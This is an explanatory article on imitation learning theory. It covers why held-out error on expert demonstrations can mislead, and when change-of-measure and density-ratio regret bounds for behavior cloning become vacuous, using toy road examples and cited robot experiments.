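# When change-of-measure bounds for imitation learning stop being informative

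## Imitation learning and states the expert never visits

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make a sequence of decisions by copying an expert. The expert may be a person driving a car, an operator moving a robot arm by remote control, or another program. The method suits tasks that are easy to demonstrate but hard to specify with a reward function. Its uses include self-driving vehicles, helicopter flight and game playing (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*).

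Demonstrations cover the states the expert visited, but once the learner acts for itself, its own actions affect which states it reaches. A proof that the learner will perform well has to extend what holds in the expert's states to the learner's, and it can fail completely if the learner reaches a state the expert never visited.

### Episodes, policies and regret

An episode is one run of the task and consists of $H$ consecutive decisions, where $H$ is called the horizon. At each step the decision-maker is in a state (such as the car's position and speed, or the current camera image), chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state. The next state depends on the current state, the action and possibly chance.

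A policy assigns a probability to each action in every state. The expert's policy is $\pi^*$ and the learner's is $\hat\pi$. $\pi^*$ is defined even in states the expert never visits. For example, an expert driver would know what to do in a ditch, but if the driver never ends up in one, no recording shows what to do there.

The expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ over an episode is $J(\pi)$, and the regret of the learner $\hat\pi$ relative to the expert $\pi^*$ is $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)$. Foster and colleagues let the total reward in an episode lie between 0 and a reward range $R$, so regret cannot exceed $R$. When the reward at each step is at most 1, $R$ equals $H$. They do not assume that the expert is optimal, so regret measures only how far the learner falls short of this particular expert, and it is negative if the learner does better.

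The state distribution $d_\pi$ records where a policy spends its time. It is the probability of being in state $s$, averaged over the steps of an episode:

$$d_\pi(s) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s).$$

Behavior cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It uses supervised learning on recorded episodes of the expert to train a policy that predicts the expert's action in each state. The learner has no other access to the expert or the task. Its error rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that its action differs from the expert's in a state drawn from $d_{\pi^*}$. Engineers estimate $\varepsilon$ as the fraction of the learner's actions that differ from the expert's on held-out demonstrations.

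### Why a good score on held-out demonstrations can mislead

In most supervised learning, a held-out test is sound because the inputs the system receives later come from the same source as the test inputs. Mislabeling one photograph does not change the next one. In a sequence of decisions, though, each action helps determine the next input.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury et al., 2021) illustrates this with a car that learns to stop at a yellow light. In the recordings, a driver who was braking a moment ago is nearly always braking now, so repeating the previous action predicts the driver's choices very well. On the road, the learner brakes once by mistake, its own braking becomes the input for the next decision, and it keeps braking. The paper calls the resulting mismatch between training states and encountered states feedback-driven covariate shift. The survey *Physical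 AI* (2026) notes that a robot policy can copy recorded actions closely and still fail if the recordings don't cover the states it encounters.

Measurements support this. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two driving models with identical prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they drove. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison on longer simulated routes with 82 variants of a driving model. Two error measures that had looked promising in the earlier work had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with an overall driving score. Unfamiliar states only partly explain the mismatch. Aich and colleagues also blame recordings that contain almost no dangerous situations, and error measures that penalize a harmless deviation as much as one that ends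 in a collision.

A robot experiment comes closer to isolating the problem. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy to pick up a ball with a cheap arm and drop it in a basket. Cowling scored 82 trained models on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared the scores with the results of 930 runs on the real arm. The group with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. In 96% of its runs, the arm never left its rest position. No held-out demonstration can contain this failure, because the human operator always moved.

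Some of that reversal comes from the scoring. Cowling measured each policy's error over the actions it executes before looking again. Longer stretches produce larger errors, and the stretch ranged from 24 steps for the group with the lowest error to 100 steps for another. The fairest comparison is between two pretrained models, SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, which both execute 50 steps at a time. After training on 200 demonstrations, their held-out errors were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but their success rates were 38% and 73%. Among runs in which the arm started moving, the success rates were 71% and 73%, so nearly all of the difference came from runs in which it never started, a failure the held-out set could not show. These results come from one task on one arm in one laboratory. The room was also dimmer during the tests than during the recordings, and some models that had rarely started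 moving did so more often under brighter light.

### Change of measure, support and vacuous bounds

The error rate is an average over the expert's states, and what matters in use is an average over the learner's. A task with two states is enough to show how a proof gets from one to the other. Suppose the expert spends 90% of its time in state 1 and 10% in state 2, while the learner splits its time evenly. The learner errs 1% of the time in state 1 and 11% of the time in state 2. Its error rate on the expert's states is

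$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.11 = 0.02,$$

and on its own states it is

$$0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.11 = 0.06.$$

Anyone who knows the errors state by state can turn the expert's average into the learner's by reweighting. Each state gets the weight "learner's frequency divided by expert's frequency", which is $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ for state 1 and $0.5/0.1 = 5$ for state 2:

$$0.9 \times \frac{0.5}{0.9} \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times \frac{0.5}{0.1} \times 0.11 = 0.06.$$

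Usually we know only the overall error of 0.02. We can then safely replace both weights with the larger one, 5 (usually called the density ratio), and conclude that the learner's error on its own states is at most $5 \times 0.02 = 0.10$. The true value, 0.06, is below this bound. Bounding an average under one distribution by an average under another in this way is called a change of measure.

If the expert instead spends all its time in state 1, the weight for state 2 becomes $0.5/0$. A learner that is always right in state 1 and always wrong in state 2 then has error 0 on the expert's states and 0.5 on its own, so no finite multiple of the first error can bound the second. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general argument in a proof about a learned model of an environment. The proof takes any set of states that one distribution reaches and the other gives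 probability zero, and puts all the error there.

They also point out an intermediate case, possible only with infinitely many states, in which the reweighting is exact but the weights are unbounded. For example, if the expert visits state $k$ with frequency $2/3^k$ and the learner with frequency $1/2^k$, every weight is finite, but the weights grow like $(3/2)^k$.

The support of a distribution is the set of states with positive probability. With finitely many states, the largest weight is finite exactly when the learner's support lies inside the expert's.

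A bound is vacuous if it is at least as large as the largest possible loss. An infinite bound is always vacuous, but a finite one can be too. If the largest weight above were 60, the bound would be $60 \times 0.02 = 1.2$, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A regret bound is vacuous once it reaches $R$. A vacuous bound is still true, and it is not evidence that the learner is bad.

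### A car that leaves the road

A toy problem shows how much can depend on a state that appears in no demonstration. A car drives for $H = 100$ steps and at each step is either on or off the road. The expert always stays on the road, but would steer straight back if it were ever off it. A policy earns a reward of 1 at each step where it acts as the expert would. The expert therefore collects 100, the reward range is 100, and the learner's regret equals its expected number of errors. At each step on the road, the learner errs with probability 0.001, and an error puts it off the road.

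In version A the learner has no idea how to drive off the road and errs at every later step. It is in error at step $t$ if its first mistake came at step $t$ or earlier, which has probability $1 - 0.999^t$. The expected number of errors is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} \left(1 - 0.999^t\right) \approx 4.89.$$

The average combines two very different kinds of episode. The learner makes no error in about 90.5% of episodes and loses 51 steps on average in the other 9.5%. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) writes the same sum in another order. A first error at step $t$ has probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and the learner then loses the remaining $H - t + 1$ steps. The paper uses this sum to explain informally why the worst-case guarantee for behavior cloning grows with the square of the horizon.

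In version B, the learner acts correctly off the road and returns one step later. It is on the road for nearly all of the 100 steps and errs with probability 0.001 on each of those steps, so the expected number of errors is about 0.1.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's action off the road | always wrong | always the expert's |
| Error rate on the expert's states | 0.001 | 0.001 |
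| Expert's share of steps off the road | 0 | 0 |
| Learner's share of steps off the road | about 4.8% | about 0.1% |
| Regret (expected errors per episode) | about 4.89 | about 0.1 |

The expert data are identical in both versions, with every demonstration showing a car on the road for 100 steps. As the held-out test set grows, the measured error rate converges to 0.001 for both learners. The learners differ only in what they do off the road, and that difference multiplies the regret by about 49. Any guarantee based only on the demonstrations and the error rate on them has to hold for both versions, so it cannot give version B a regret bound below 4.89.

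### Unreachable, rare and merely missing states

People say that the expert "never visited" a state in three situations that have little in common.

In the example, the expert has exactly zero probability of being off the road. The car could go there, but the expert's policy never takes it there, so no number of further demonstrations would include it. Spencer and colleagues place such states in the "hard" regime of imitation learning, where the learner also cannot represent the expert's policy exactly. If a mistake takes the learner to one of these states, it cannot learn from the recordings how to recover.

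They contrast this with an expert that visits every state with at least some small probability. Suppose the expert in the road example did stray, on one step in 10,000, and steered back. The learner in version A would get those steps wrong, and its error rate on the expert's states would rise from 0.0010 to about 0.0011. In version B it would stay at 0.0010. The difference is small, but a large enough held-out set would now reveal it. Learning about a rarely visited state takes a lot of data, but it is possible, unlike learning about a state the expert never visits.

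Cowling's motionless arm shows that whether a state is rare or unreachable can depend on how the state is defined. The original recordings include idle frames at the start, before the operator moves the arm. If the state is only the camera image and the joint positions, the expert visited the rest position, and the failing policy stayed there far too long. If the state also includes elapsed time, no operator ever visited the state in which the arm is still at rest near the end of the 30-second limit. The correct action on the idle frames is to hold still, so a policy that never starts scores well on them. When Cowling cut these frames from the training data, success for otherwise matching models rose from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70, although their held-out scores, computed on trimmed recordings, looked slightly worse.

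A dataset can also miss states that the expert does reach. A state that comes up in 1% of the expert's episodes is missing from 100 demonstrations with probability $0.99^{100}$, about 37%, and from 1,000 demonstrations with probability about 0.004%. Rajaraman and colleagues study this case for an expert that always takes the same action in the same state at the same step. A learner that copies every recorded action then makes no errors on its training data, so its true error rate comes entirely from states missing from the sample. A state that the expert reaches with probability $p$ at a given step contributes at most $p(1-p)^N$ to the expected error at that step after $N$ demonstrations. This is always below $1/N$, so the expected error at that step is below the number of states divided by $N$, a bound that shrinks as demonstrations are added.

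*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) constructs a problem with both missing and unreachable states. It has many possible starting states, all but one of which have a small probability $q$. Each of these low-probability states is absent from $n$ demonstrations with probability $(1-q)^n$, which falls toward zero as $n$ grows. The problem also has states that the expert never visits, whatever $n$ is. A list of recorded states does not show which kind an absent state is. If a state is absent from 1,000 independent demonstrations, the usual 95% upper confidence bound on the probability that the expert reaches it in an episode is about 0.3%. The true probability could still be zero, in which case no finite weight exists.

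## The worst-case guarantee and what makes it tight

A guarantee is possible even for a learner that reaches states the expert never visits, if we assume the worst, namely that it earns nothing more once it has left the expert's path. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a regret bound for behavior cloning that grows with the square of the horizon. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it in terms of costs. For rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, it becomes

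$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le H^2\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the expert's states.

### Following learner and expert until they disagree

Suppose for now that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. The expert and the learner each drive a copy of the car from the same starting point. Random events affect both copies identically, so the same action in the same state leads to the same next state. The copies therefore stay in the same state until the learner's action first differs from the expert's.

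Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the learner's error rate at step $t$ alone, on the states the expert occupies at that step. The average of these rates is $\varepsilon$, so they add up to $H\varepsilon$. The copies can separate at step $t$ only if the learner errs in the state the expert occupies at that step, which has probability $\varepsilon_t$. The probability that they have separated by step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$. If they are still together, their rewards at step $t$ are equal. If not, the rewards differ by at most 1. Adding up over the episode gives

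$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \sum_{t=1}^{H} (\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} (H-t+1)\,\varepsilon_t \le H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon_t = H^2\varepsilon.$$

In the middle sum, an error at step $t$ loses at most the reward from that step and the $H-t$ steps after it. The last inequality replaces $H-t+1$ with its upper bound $H$.

The argument uses no density ratio, so the bound $H^2\varepsilon$ stays finite even when the learner reaches states the expert never visits. Because the argument assumes nothing about those states, the bound has to allow for a learner that never recovers.

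For the car with $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$. Keeping the middle sum gives $0.001 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 100) = 5.05$. The true regret in version A, where the learner cannot recover once off the road, is 4.89. The gap between 5.05 and 4.89 arises because adding the error rates slightly overstates the chance of separation (0.1 instead of 0.095 by the last step). In version B, where the learner steers straight back, the bounds are the same but the true regret is about 0.1.

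Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, reach the same bound by separating the episodes in which the two policies match at every step from the rest. Those remaining episodes have total probability at most $H\varepsilon$ under the expert, and each has total reward at most $H$.

Syed and Schapire give the example of an optimal expert who tosses a coin to choose between two equally good actions. A learner that always takes one of them disagrees with the expert half the time but loses nothing. For a deterministic learner copying an expert who may randomize, they prove a regret bound of $2H^2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and another of $4H^3\varepsilon + \Delta$ if the expert is within $\Delta$ of optimal. Even with $\Delta = 0$, both bounds are vacuous unless $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(4H^2)$, which for $H = 100$ means fewer than one disagreement in 40,000 decisions.

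Rajaraman and colleagues recover the $H^2\varepsilon$ bound for stochastic experts by redefining $\varepsilon$ to measure the total variation distance between the learner's and expert's action probabilities. This distance is the smallest chance of disagreement that any pairing of their random choices can achieve, so the error is zero when the learner has the same action probabilities as the expert.

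### One error per episode is enough to lose everything

The bound $H^2\varepsilon$ reaches $H$, the largest possible loss, when $\varepsilon = 1/H$, which is an average of one error per episode on the expert's states. With 100 decisions per episode, this threshold is an error rate of 1%. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second for 20 seconds has $H = 1{,}000$, so the bound is informative only if the policy's error rate is below 0.1%.

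This threshold is tight. A learner that always gets the first step wrong and makes no other error on the expert's states has an error rate of exactly $1/H$, and it loses all the reward if the first step decides the episode.

The same idea shows that the bound is tight for smaller error rates too, using only three states: a start state, a road and a ditch. In the start state, the expert's action earns 1 and leads to the road, where the expert earns 1 at every step. Any other action earns nothing and leads to the ditch, where the learner earns nothing for the rest of the episode. Suppose the learner errs in the start state with probability $H\varepsilon$ and never errs on the road. The expert spends one of its $H$ steps in the start state, so the learner's error rate on the expert's states is $H\varepsilon / H = \varepsilon$. The learner loses all $H$ rewards with probability $H\varepsilon$,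 so its regret is exactly $H^2\varepsilon$.

If $J$ is expected total cost and each step in the bad case costs 1, the learner's expected total cost is $(1 - \varepsilon H)J(\pi^*) + H^2\varepsilon$. Ross and colleagues report the same expression for the example Ross and Bagnell used to show that the guarantee is tight.

They also cite an earlier example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. It learns from correct previous items but in use has to rely on its own last prediction. The expected number of mistakes is

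$$\frac{H}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{H+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

This is the result if every slip switches the program from right to wrong or from wrong to right. With $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the formula gives 4.73, slightly less than the 4.89 of version A, because a second slip can make the program right again. For small $\varepsilon$, the count still grows with the square of the horizon.

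The regret bound depends heavily on when errors occur. With 100 steps and an average error rate of 0.001 on the expert's states, the middle sum above allows a regret of up to 10 if all the errors fall on the first step, but only 0.1 if they all fall on the last. Anyone with held-out demonstrations can estimate the error rate at each step and compute $\sum_t (H-t+1)\varepsilon_t$ instead of $H^2\varepsilon$. The per-step estimates are noisier, but the sum can give a useful bound when $H^2\varepsilon$ is vacuous.

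### An exact formula for regret

Regret also has an exact expression, which shows what a bound has to estimate. Let the learner drive for the first $t$ steps and the expert for the rest, and let $J_t$ be the expected total reward of this combination. Then $J_0 = J(\pi^*)$, $J_H = J(\hat\pi)$, and

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} (J_{t-1} - J_t).$$

The combinations behind $J_{t-1}$ and $J_t$ differ at a single step. In both, the learner drives for the first $t-1$ steps, so both arrive at step $t$ with the learner's distribution of states at that step, $d^t_{\hat\pi}$. The expert then chooses the action in one and the learner in the other, after which the expert drives to the end in both. Write $Q^{\pi^*}_t(s,a)$ for the expected reward from step $t$ onward when the car takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert drives from then on. A policy in place of $a$ means an average over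 that policy's actions. The result is the performance-difference identity:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^t_{\hat\pi}}\left[ Q^{\pi^*}_t(s,\pi^*) - Q^{\pi^*}_t(s,\hat\pi) \right].$$

Each term is zero where learner and expert agree. Where they disagree, it is at most $\mu$, the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. This quantity is called recoverability. If $\hat\varepsilon$ is the learner's error rate on its own states, then

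$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \mu H \hat\varepsilon.$$

Ross and colleagues prove this bound and need the limit $\mu$ only in states the learner actually reaches.

We get another exact formula if the expert acts first and the learner finishes, and Rajaraman and colleagues use that order to prove the $H^2\varepsilon$ bound. The average is now over the expert's states, but the reward lost after an error depends on how the learner acts from then on. So we can have either an average over states that the demonstrations cover or a continuation by the expert, but not both. With only demonstrations, the learner's behavior after an error is unknown, so the proof has to allow for the loss of every remaining reward.

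It is therefore important to check which states an error rate is measured on. Spencer and colleagues state the $H^2\varepsilon$ theorem with the error rate on the learner's states and cite Ross and colleagues for it, but the theorem in that paper uses the error rate on the expert's states. The version with the learner's states is also true, because it follows from the bound $\mu H\hat\varepsilon$ and $\mu$ cannot exceed $H$, but it is much less useful. In road version A, the learner errs on 4.89% of its own steps, so this version gives a bound of 489, far above the maximum loss of 100. The original theorem gives a bound of 10 and needs only the held-out error rate.

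### What recoverability adds

A learner may fail to recover because it does not know how, or because nobody could. The value of $\mu$ distinguishes these cases. In both versions of the road example, $\mu = 1$ because the expert steers straight back and loses only the reward for the wrong action. Version C adds a ravine beside the road. Nobody earns any reward after falling in, so an error at the first step reduces the total reward by 100, and $\mu = 100$. We assume that the learner in version C would take the expert's actions in the ravine, even though they earn nothing.

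| | Version A: only the expert can recover | Version B: the learner recovers too | Version C: nobody can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate on the expert's states | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $H^2\varepsilon$ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Error rate on the learner's own states | 4.89% | about 0.1% | 0.095% |
| $\mu$ | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| $\mu H\hat\varepsilon$ | 4.89 | about 0.1 | 9.5 |
| True regret | 4.89 | about 0.1 | 4.89 |

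Versions A and C have the same regret for different reasons. Teaching the learner to steer back to the road would remove nearly all of the regret in version A but none of it in version C, where the learner can reduce regret only by making fewer errors while on the road.

Ross and colleagues point out that $\mu$ is at most 1 if the cost only counts disagreements with the expert. It also stays small if the expert can return to its usual states within a few steps of a mistake. They connect this to mixing, which is how quickly the influence of the starting state fades. If that influence decays under the expert's policy at an exponential rate $\delta$ per step, $\mu$ is at most of order $1/(1-e^{-\delta})$. That expression is about 2.5 for $\delta = 0.5$ and about 100 for $\delta = 0.01$, so slow recovery can eliminate the whole advantage in a task of 100 steps.

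The bound $\mu H\hat\varepsilon$ becomes vacuous at $\hat\varepsilon = 1/\mu$, however long the episode is. But recordings of the expert are not enough to measure $\hat\varepsilon$, which requires running the learner and asking the expert what it would have done in the states the learner reached, as the interactive algorithm DAgger does. A small $\mu$ alone does not improve a guarantee based on held-out demonstrations, as version A shows.

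### How many demonstrations the worst case requires

The three-state example shows how much a policy with a given error rate can lose, but not that behavior cloning would produce such a policy. Rajaraman and colleagues note that behavior cloning has zero regret on Ross and Bagnell's example after a single demonstration. The same holds in the three-state problem, because one demonstration contains both the start state and the road. To find how badly imitation can do with a given amount of data, we have to let the error rate depend on the number of demonstrations.

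Rajaraman and colleagues do this for problems with a finite number of states $S$ and $N$ recorded episodes. If the expert never randomizes, a learner that copies every recorded action has an expected error rate below $S/N$, as explained earlier. Their proof tightens this to $4S/(9N)$, and multiplying by $H^2$ gives

$$J(\pi^*) - \mathbb{E}[J(\hat\pi)] \le \frac{4}{9}\,\frac{SH^2}{N}.$$

When the expert may randomize, a learner that takes each action in each recorded state as often as the expert did there has expected regret of at most $SH^2 \ln N / N$. Bounding the regret through total variation distance would give a worse result, because estimating a whole distribution over actions takes many samples. The proof instead compares the learner with an imaginary one that also has a sample of the expert's action in every unrecorded state. The imaginary learner earns exactly the expert's reward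 on average, so the real one can fall short only in episodes that reach an unrecorded state. The probability of such an episode is at most $SH\ln N/N$.

No learner can beat $SH^2/N$ by more than a constant factor on every problem. The proof uses states that the expert visits but that are often missing from the data. At every step, the expert lands in a freshly drawn state. Each of $S-2$ rare states has probability $1/(N+1)$, and one common state has the rest. The correct action gives a reward of 1 and leads to another fresh draw, while any other action leads to a bad state with no reward and no exit. The correct action is chosen independently at random for each state at each step, so the expert's actions in the recorded states give no information about the correct actions in the others.

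At a given step, a rare state has about a 37% chance of being missing from the data, however large $N$ is, because the state's own probability shrinks as $N$ grows. The learner can only guess what to do in a missing state. With $S = 1{,}000$ and $N = 10{,}000$, missing states make up about 3.7% of the draws at each step. If there are two actions, half of the guesses are wrong, so the error rate is about 1.8%. Over an episode of $H = 10$ steps, the best possible learner loses about 0.96 of the 10 available rewards.

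| $S = 1{,}000$, $H = 10$, largest possible loss 10 | $N = 10{,}000$ | $N = 100{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| $SH^2/N$ without any constant | 10 | 1 |
| Upper bound, expert never randomizes | 4.4 | 0.44 |
| Upper bound, any expert | 92 | 11.5 |
| Regret of the best learner in the construction | 0.96 | 0.10 |

Papers often report only the rate $SH^2/N$, which is not enough to tell whether a bound is vacuous. At 10,000 demonstrations the rate equals 10, which looks vacuous, but the proven bound for an expert who never randomizes is 4.4. If the expert may randomize, the proven bound is still vacuous at 100,000 demonstrations and drops below 10 only at about 117,000.

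These figures are averages over possible datasets, but an engineer has only one dataset. For an expert who never randomizes, Rajaraman and colleagues also give a bound that holds with a chosen probability over datasets. With the constants from their proof and a probability of 95%, this bound is about 9.5 at 10,000 demonstrations, barely below the maximum loss, and about 0.95 at 100,000.

One factor of $H$ in the lower bound comes from the rewards that remain after a mistake. The other comes from an expert whose correct actions at different steps are unrelated, so with 1,000 states and 10 steps there are 10,000 separate actions to learn. If each state had one correct action for the whole episode, every demonstration would offer ten chances to see it, and the probability that a rare state is missing from the data would fall from 37% to about 0.005%. When the learner uses the same policy at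 every step, Foster and colleagues obtain linear growth in $H$ by training it to minimize log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the expert's action.

### Why asking the expert does not help here

The lower bound still holds if the learner can run its own episodes and ask the expert for the correct action in every state it reaches. In the construction, a learner that departs from the expert's action enters the bad state and sees nothing new until the episode ends. It learns most by following the expert at every step, which produces another demonstration, so running $N$ episodes gives it no more information than receiving $N$ demonstrations at the outset.

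This is consistent with the bound $\mu H\hat\varepsilon$. Even the expert cannot leave the bad state, so $\mu = H$ and the bound is again quadratic in $H$. The construction is a version C problem, where teaching the learner to recover does not help. It proves that querying the expert does not help in some problems, but it does not establish how much querying helps when the expert can recover.

Knowing how actions change the state also helps the learner. Rajaraman and colleagues study a learner that has the exact transition probabilities, for example from a perfect simulator, and an expert who never randomizes. Their algorithm splits the recordings in half and copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half. In other states, it chooses actions so that, among episodes that leave the first half's states, its visits match the frequencies in the second half. Its regret grows as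 $SH^{3/2}/N$, which is slower in $H$ than the best rate without the transition probabilities. Their lower bound for this setting is of order $SH/N$, so a gap remains. In their proofs, the new bound is $\frac{16}{3}SH^{3/2}/N$, which is smaller than behavior cloning's $\frac{4}{9}SH^2/N$ only for episodes of more than 144 steps.

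## Bounding the learner's error with a density ratio

*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) combines the two bounds so far in one lemma. The first, $H^2\varepsilon$, does not account for recovery, and the second, $\mu H\hat\varepsilon$, needs an error rate that we cannot measure from recordings. If the learner visits no state much more often than the expert does, we can keep the factor $\mu$ and still use the held-out error rate. The resulting bound is $HC\mu\varepsilon$, where $C$ is the density ratio.

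### The derivation and the step that can fail

As before, the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Suppose also that the learner uses the same policy at every step, and let $e(s)$ be the probability that its action in state $s$ differs from the expert's. In the performance-difference identity, each disagreement costs at most $\mu$, so

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \mu\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_s d^t_{\hat\pi}(s)\,e(s) = \mu H\sum_s d_{\hat\pi}(s)\,e(s).$$

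The equality holds because $e(s)$ does not change from step to step, so only the average time spent in each state matters. Next, multiply and divide each term by the expert's frequency:

$$\sum_s d_{\hat\pi}(s)\,e(s) = \sum_s d_{\pi^*}(s)\,\frac{d_{\hat\pi}(s)}{d_{\pi^*}(s)}\,e(s).$$

**This step fails if $d_{\pi^*}(s) = 0$ for a state the learner reaches.** If it succeeds, replace every ratio with the largest one, $C = \max_s d_{\hat\pi}(s)/d_{\pi^*}(s)$. What remains is the error rate on the expert's states:

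$$\sum_s d_{\hat\pi}(s)\,e(s) \le C\sum_s d_{\pi^*}(s)\,e(s) = C\varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le HC\mu\varepsilon.$$

The bound is exact when every error adds the full $\mu$ to the regret and all the errors occur in states where the ratio is largest. Otherwise, the bound overstates the regret.

In version A of the road example, the expert's frequency off the road is zero. The learner spends about 4.8% of its steps there and errs on all of them, which accounts for 98% of its errors. The term for that state becomes $0 \times (0.048/0) \times 1$, which is undefined. Dropping the term would leave only the errors on the road, about 0.00095 per step, while the learner's true error rate on its own states is 0.0489.

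Some definitions of the ratio leave out states that the expert never visits. In *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) study a cloned policy that improves through human comparisons of whole episodes. They take the largest ratio only where the expert's probability is positive, and assume that these positive probabilities never fall below some minimum. On the states of version A, this ratio would be 0.95. Substituting it for $C$ would give 0.095, which is not a valid bound because the regret is 4.89. A proof that uses a restricted ratio has to account separately for the time the learner spends outside the expert's support.

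The argument is older than its use in imitation learning. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) proved the performance-difference identity for tasks with discounted rewards and combined it with a density ratio. They used this to bound how far a trained policy could fall short of the best one if no other policy offered much improvement in the states the trained policy visits. Their ratio has the best policy's state-visit frequencies in the numerator and the trained policy's in the denominator, because the training data come from the trained policy.

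Kakade and Langford could also prevent division by zero, because they assumed that the algorithm can start episodes in states drawn from any distribution the designer chooses. If that distribution gives every state some probability, the denominator is never zero. In behavior cloning, the denominator is the expert's probability of visiting a state, and nobody can change it when the set of recordings is fixed.

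### Three tests for a density-ratio bound

Anyone who has a bound of the form $HC\mu\varepsilon$ can check whether it is informative by asking:

1. Does the learner ever reach a state outside the expert's support? If so, $C$ is infinite.
2. Is $C\mu$ at least $H$? If so, the bound is no better than $H^2\varepsilon$.
3. Is $C\mu\varepsilon$ at least 1? If so, the bound is at least $H$ and therefore vacuous.

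For $H = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\mu = 1$, the worst-case bound $H^2\varepsilon$ is 10 and the largest possible loss is 100.

| $C$ | $HC\mu\varepsilon$ | Smaller of $HC\mu\varepsilon$ and $H^2\varepsilon$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50 times smaller than $H^2\varepsilon$ |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 times smaller than $H^2\varepsilon$ |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | no better than $H^2\varepsilon$ |
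| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | vacuous |
| infinite | infinite | 10 | vacuous |

$C$ is infinite if the learner ever leaves the expert's support, however rarely this happens. Suppose a learner drives off the road in one episode in a million and is otherwise perfect. It can lose at most 100 in that episode, so its regret is at most 0.0001, yet $C$ is infinite. With continuous states, $C$ compares probability densities and can be infinite even when the learner makes only a tiny error. If a vehicle moves deterministically and the expert always follows exactly the same line, a learner that drives one millimeter to the left is outside the expert's support.

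In the table, the density ratio stops being useful at $C = 100$, before the bound becomes vacuous at $C = 1{,}000$. This order holds whenever $\varepsilon$ is below $1/H$. At higher error rates $H^2\varepsilon$ is vacuous, but a modest density ratio can still give an informative bound. If the robot that makes 1,000 decisions in 20 seconds errs on 1% of the expert's states, $H^2\varepsilon$ is 10,000, ten times the largest possible loss. With $C = 2$ and $\mu = 1$, the density-ratio bound is 20 out of a possible 1,000.

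The recoverability constant $\mu$ determines how large the density ratio can be before the bound stops improving on $H^2\varepsilon$. Spencer and colleagues write this constant as $u$. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) writes it as $H$, which stands for the horizon here, and describes it as roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake. If recovery takes 20 steps and loses 1 unit of reward per step, $\mu$ is 20, and in an episode of 100 steps the bound improves on $H^2\varepsilon$ only if the density ratio is below $100/20 = 5$.

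$C$ is at least 1, because otherwise the learner would visit every state less often than the expert does, and its frequencies could not add up to 1. So when nobody can recover from a mistake and $\mu = H$, the density-ratio bound is at least $H^2\varepsilon$, however closely the learner's states match the expert's.

The last two tests need a different comparison when a task gives reward only for success. If an arm receives a reward of 1 when the ball ends up in the basket and 0 otherwise, the reward range $R$ is 1 however many decisions the episode contains. The probability that the learner ever departs from the expert's actions is at most $H\varepsilon$, and doing so loses at most $R$, so the worst-case bound is $RH\varepsilon$. The density-ratio bound improves on this only if $C\mu < R$, and it is vacuous once $HC\mu\varepsilon$ reaches $R$. With $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the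 worst-case bound is a loss of 10 percentage points in the success rate. If one wrong action lowers the chance of success by at most 2 percentage points when the expert takes over, then $\mu = 0.02$, and any ratio below 50 gives a better guarantee. If one wrong action can ruin the task, then $\mu = 1$, and no density ratio gives a better guarantee than the worst-case bound.

### The road without wind and with it

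On the original road, the expert never leaves the road, but both learners sometimes do, so $C$ is infinite in versions A and B. This proof fails when $C$ is infinite, whether the learner does badly, as in version A (regret 4.89), or well, as in version B (regret 0.1). Foster and colleagues start from the same performance-difference identity but bound the regret by comparing the probabilities, $p$ and $q$, that the two policies give to whole episodes. Their measure is the squared Hellinger distance $D_H^2$, the integral of $(\sqrt{p} - \sqrt{q})^2$ over all episodes. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no common support, so it is always finite.

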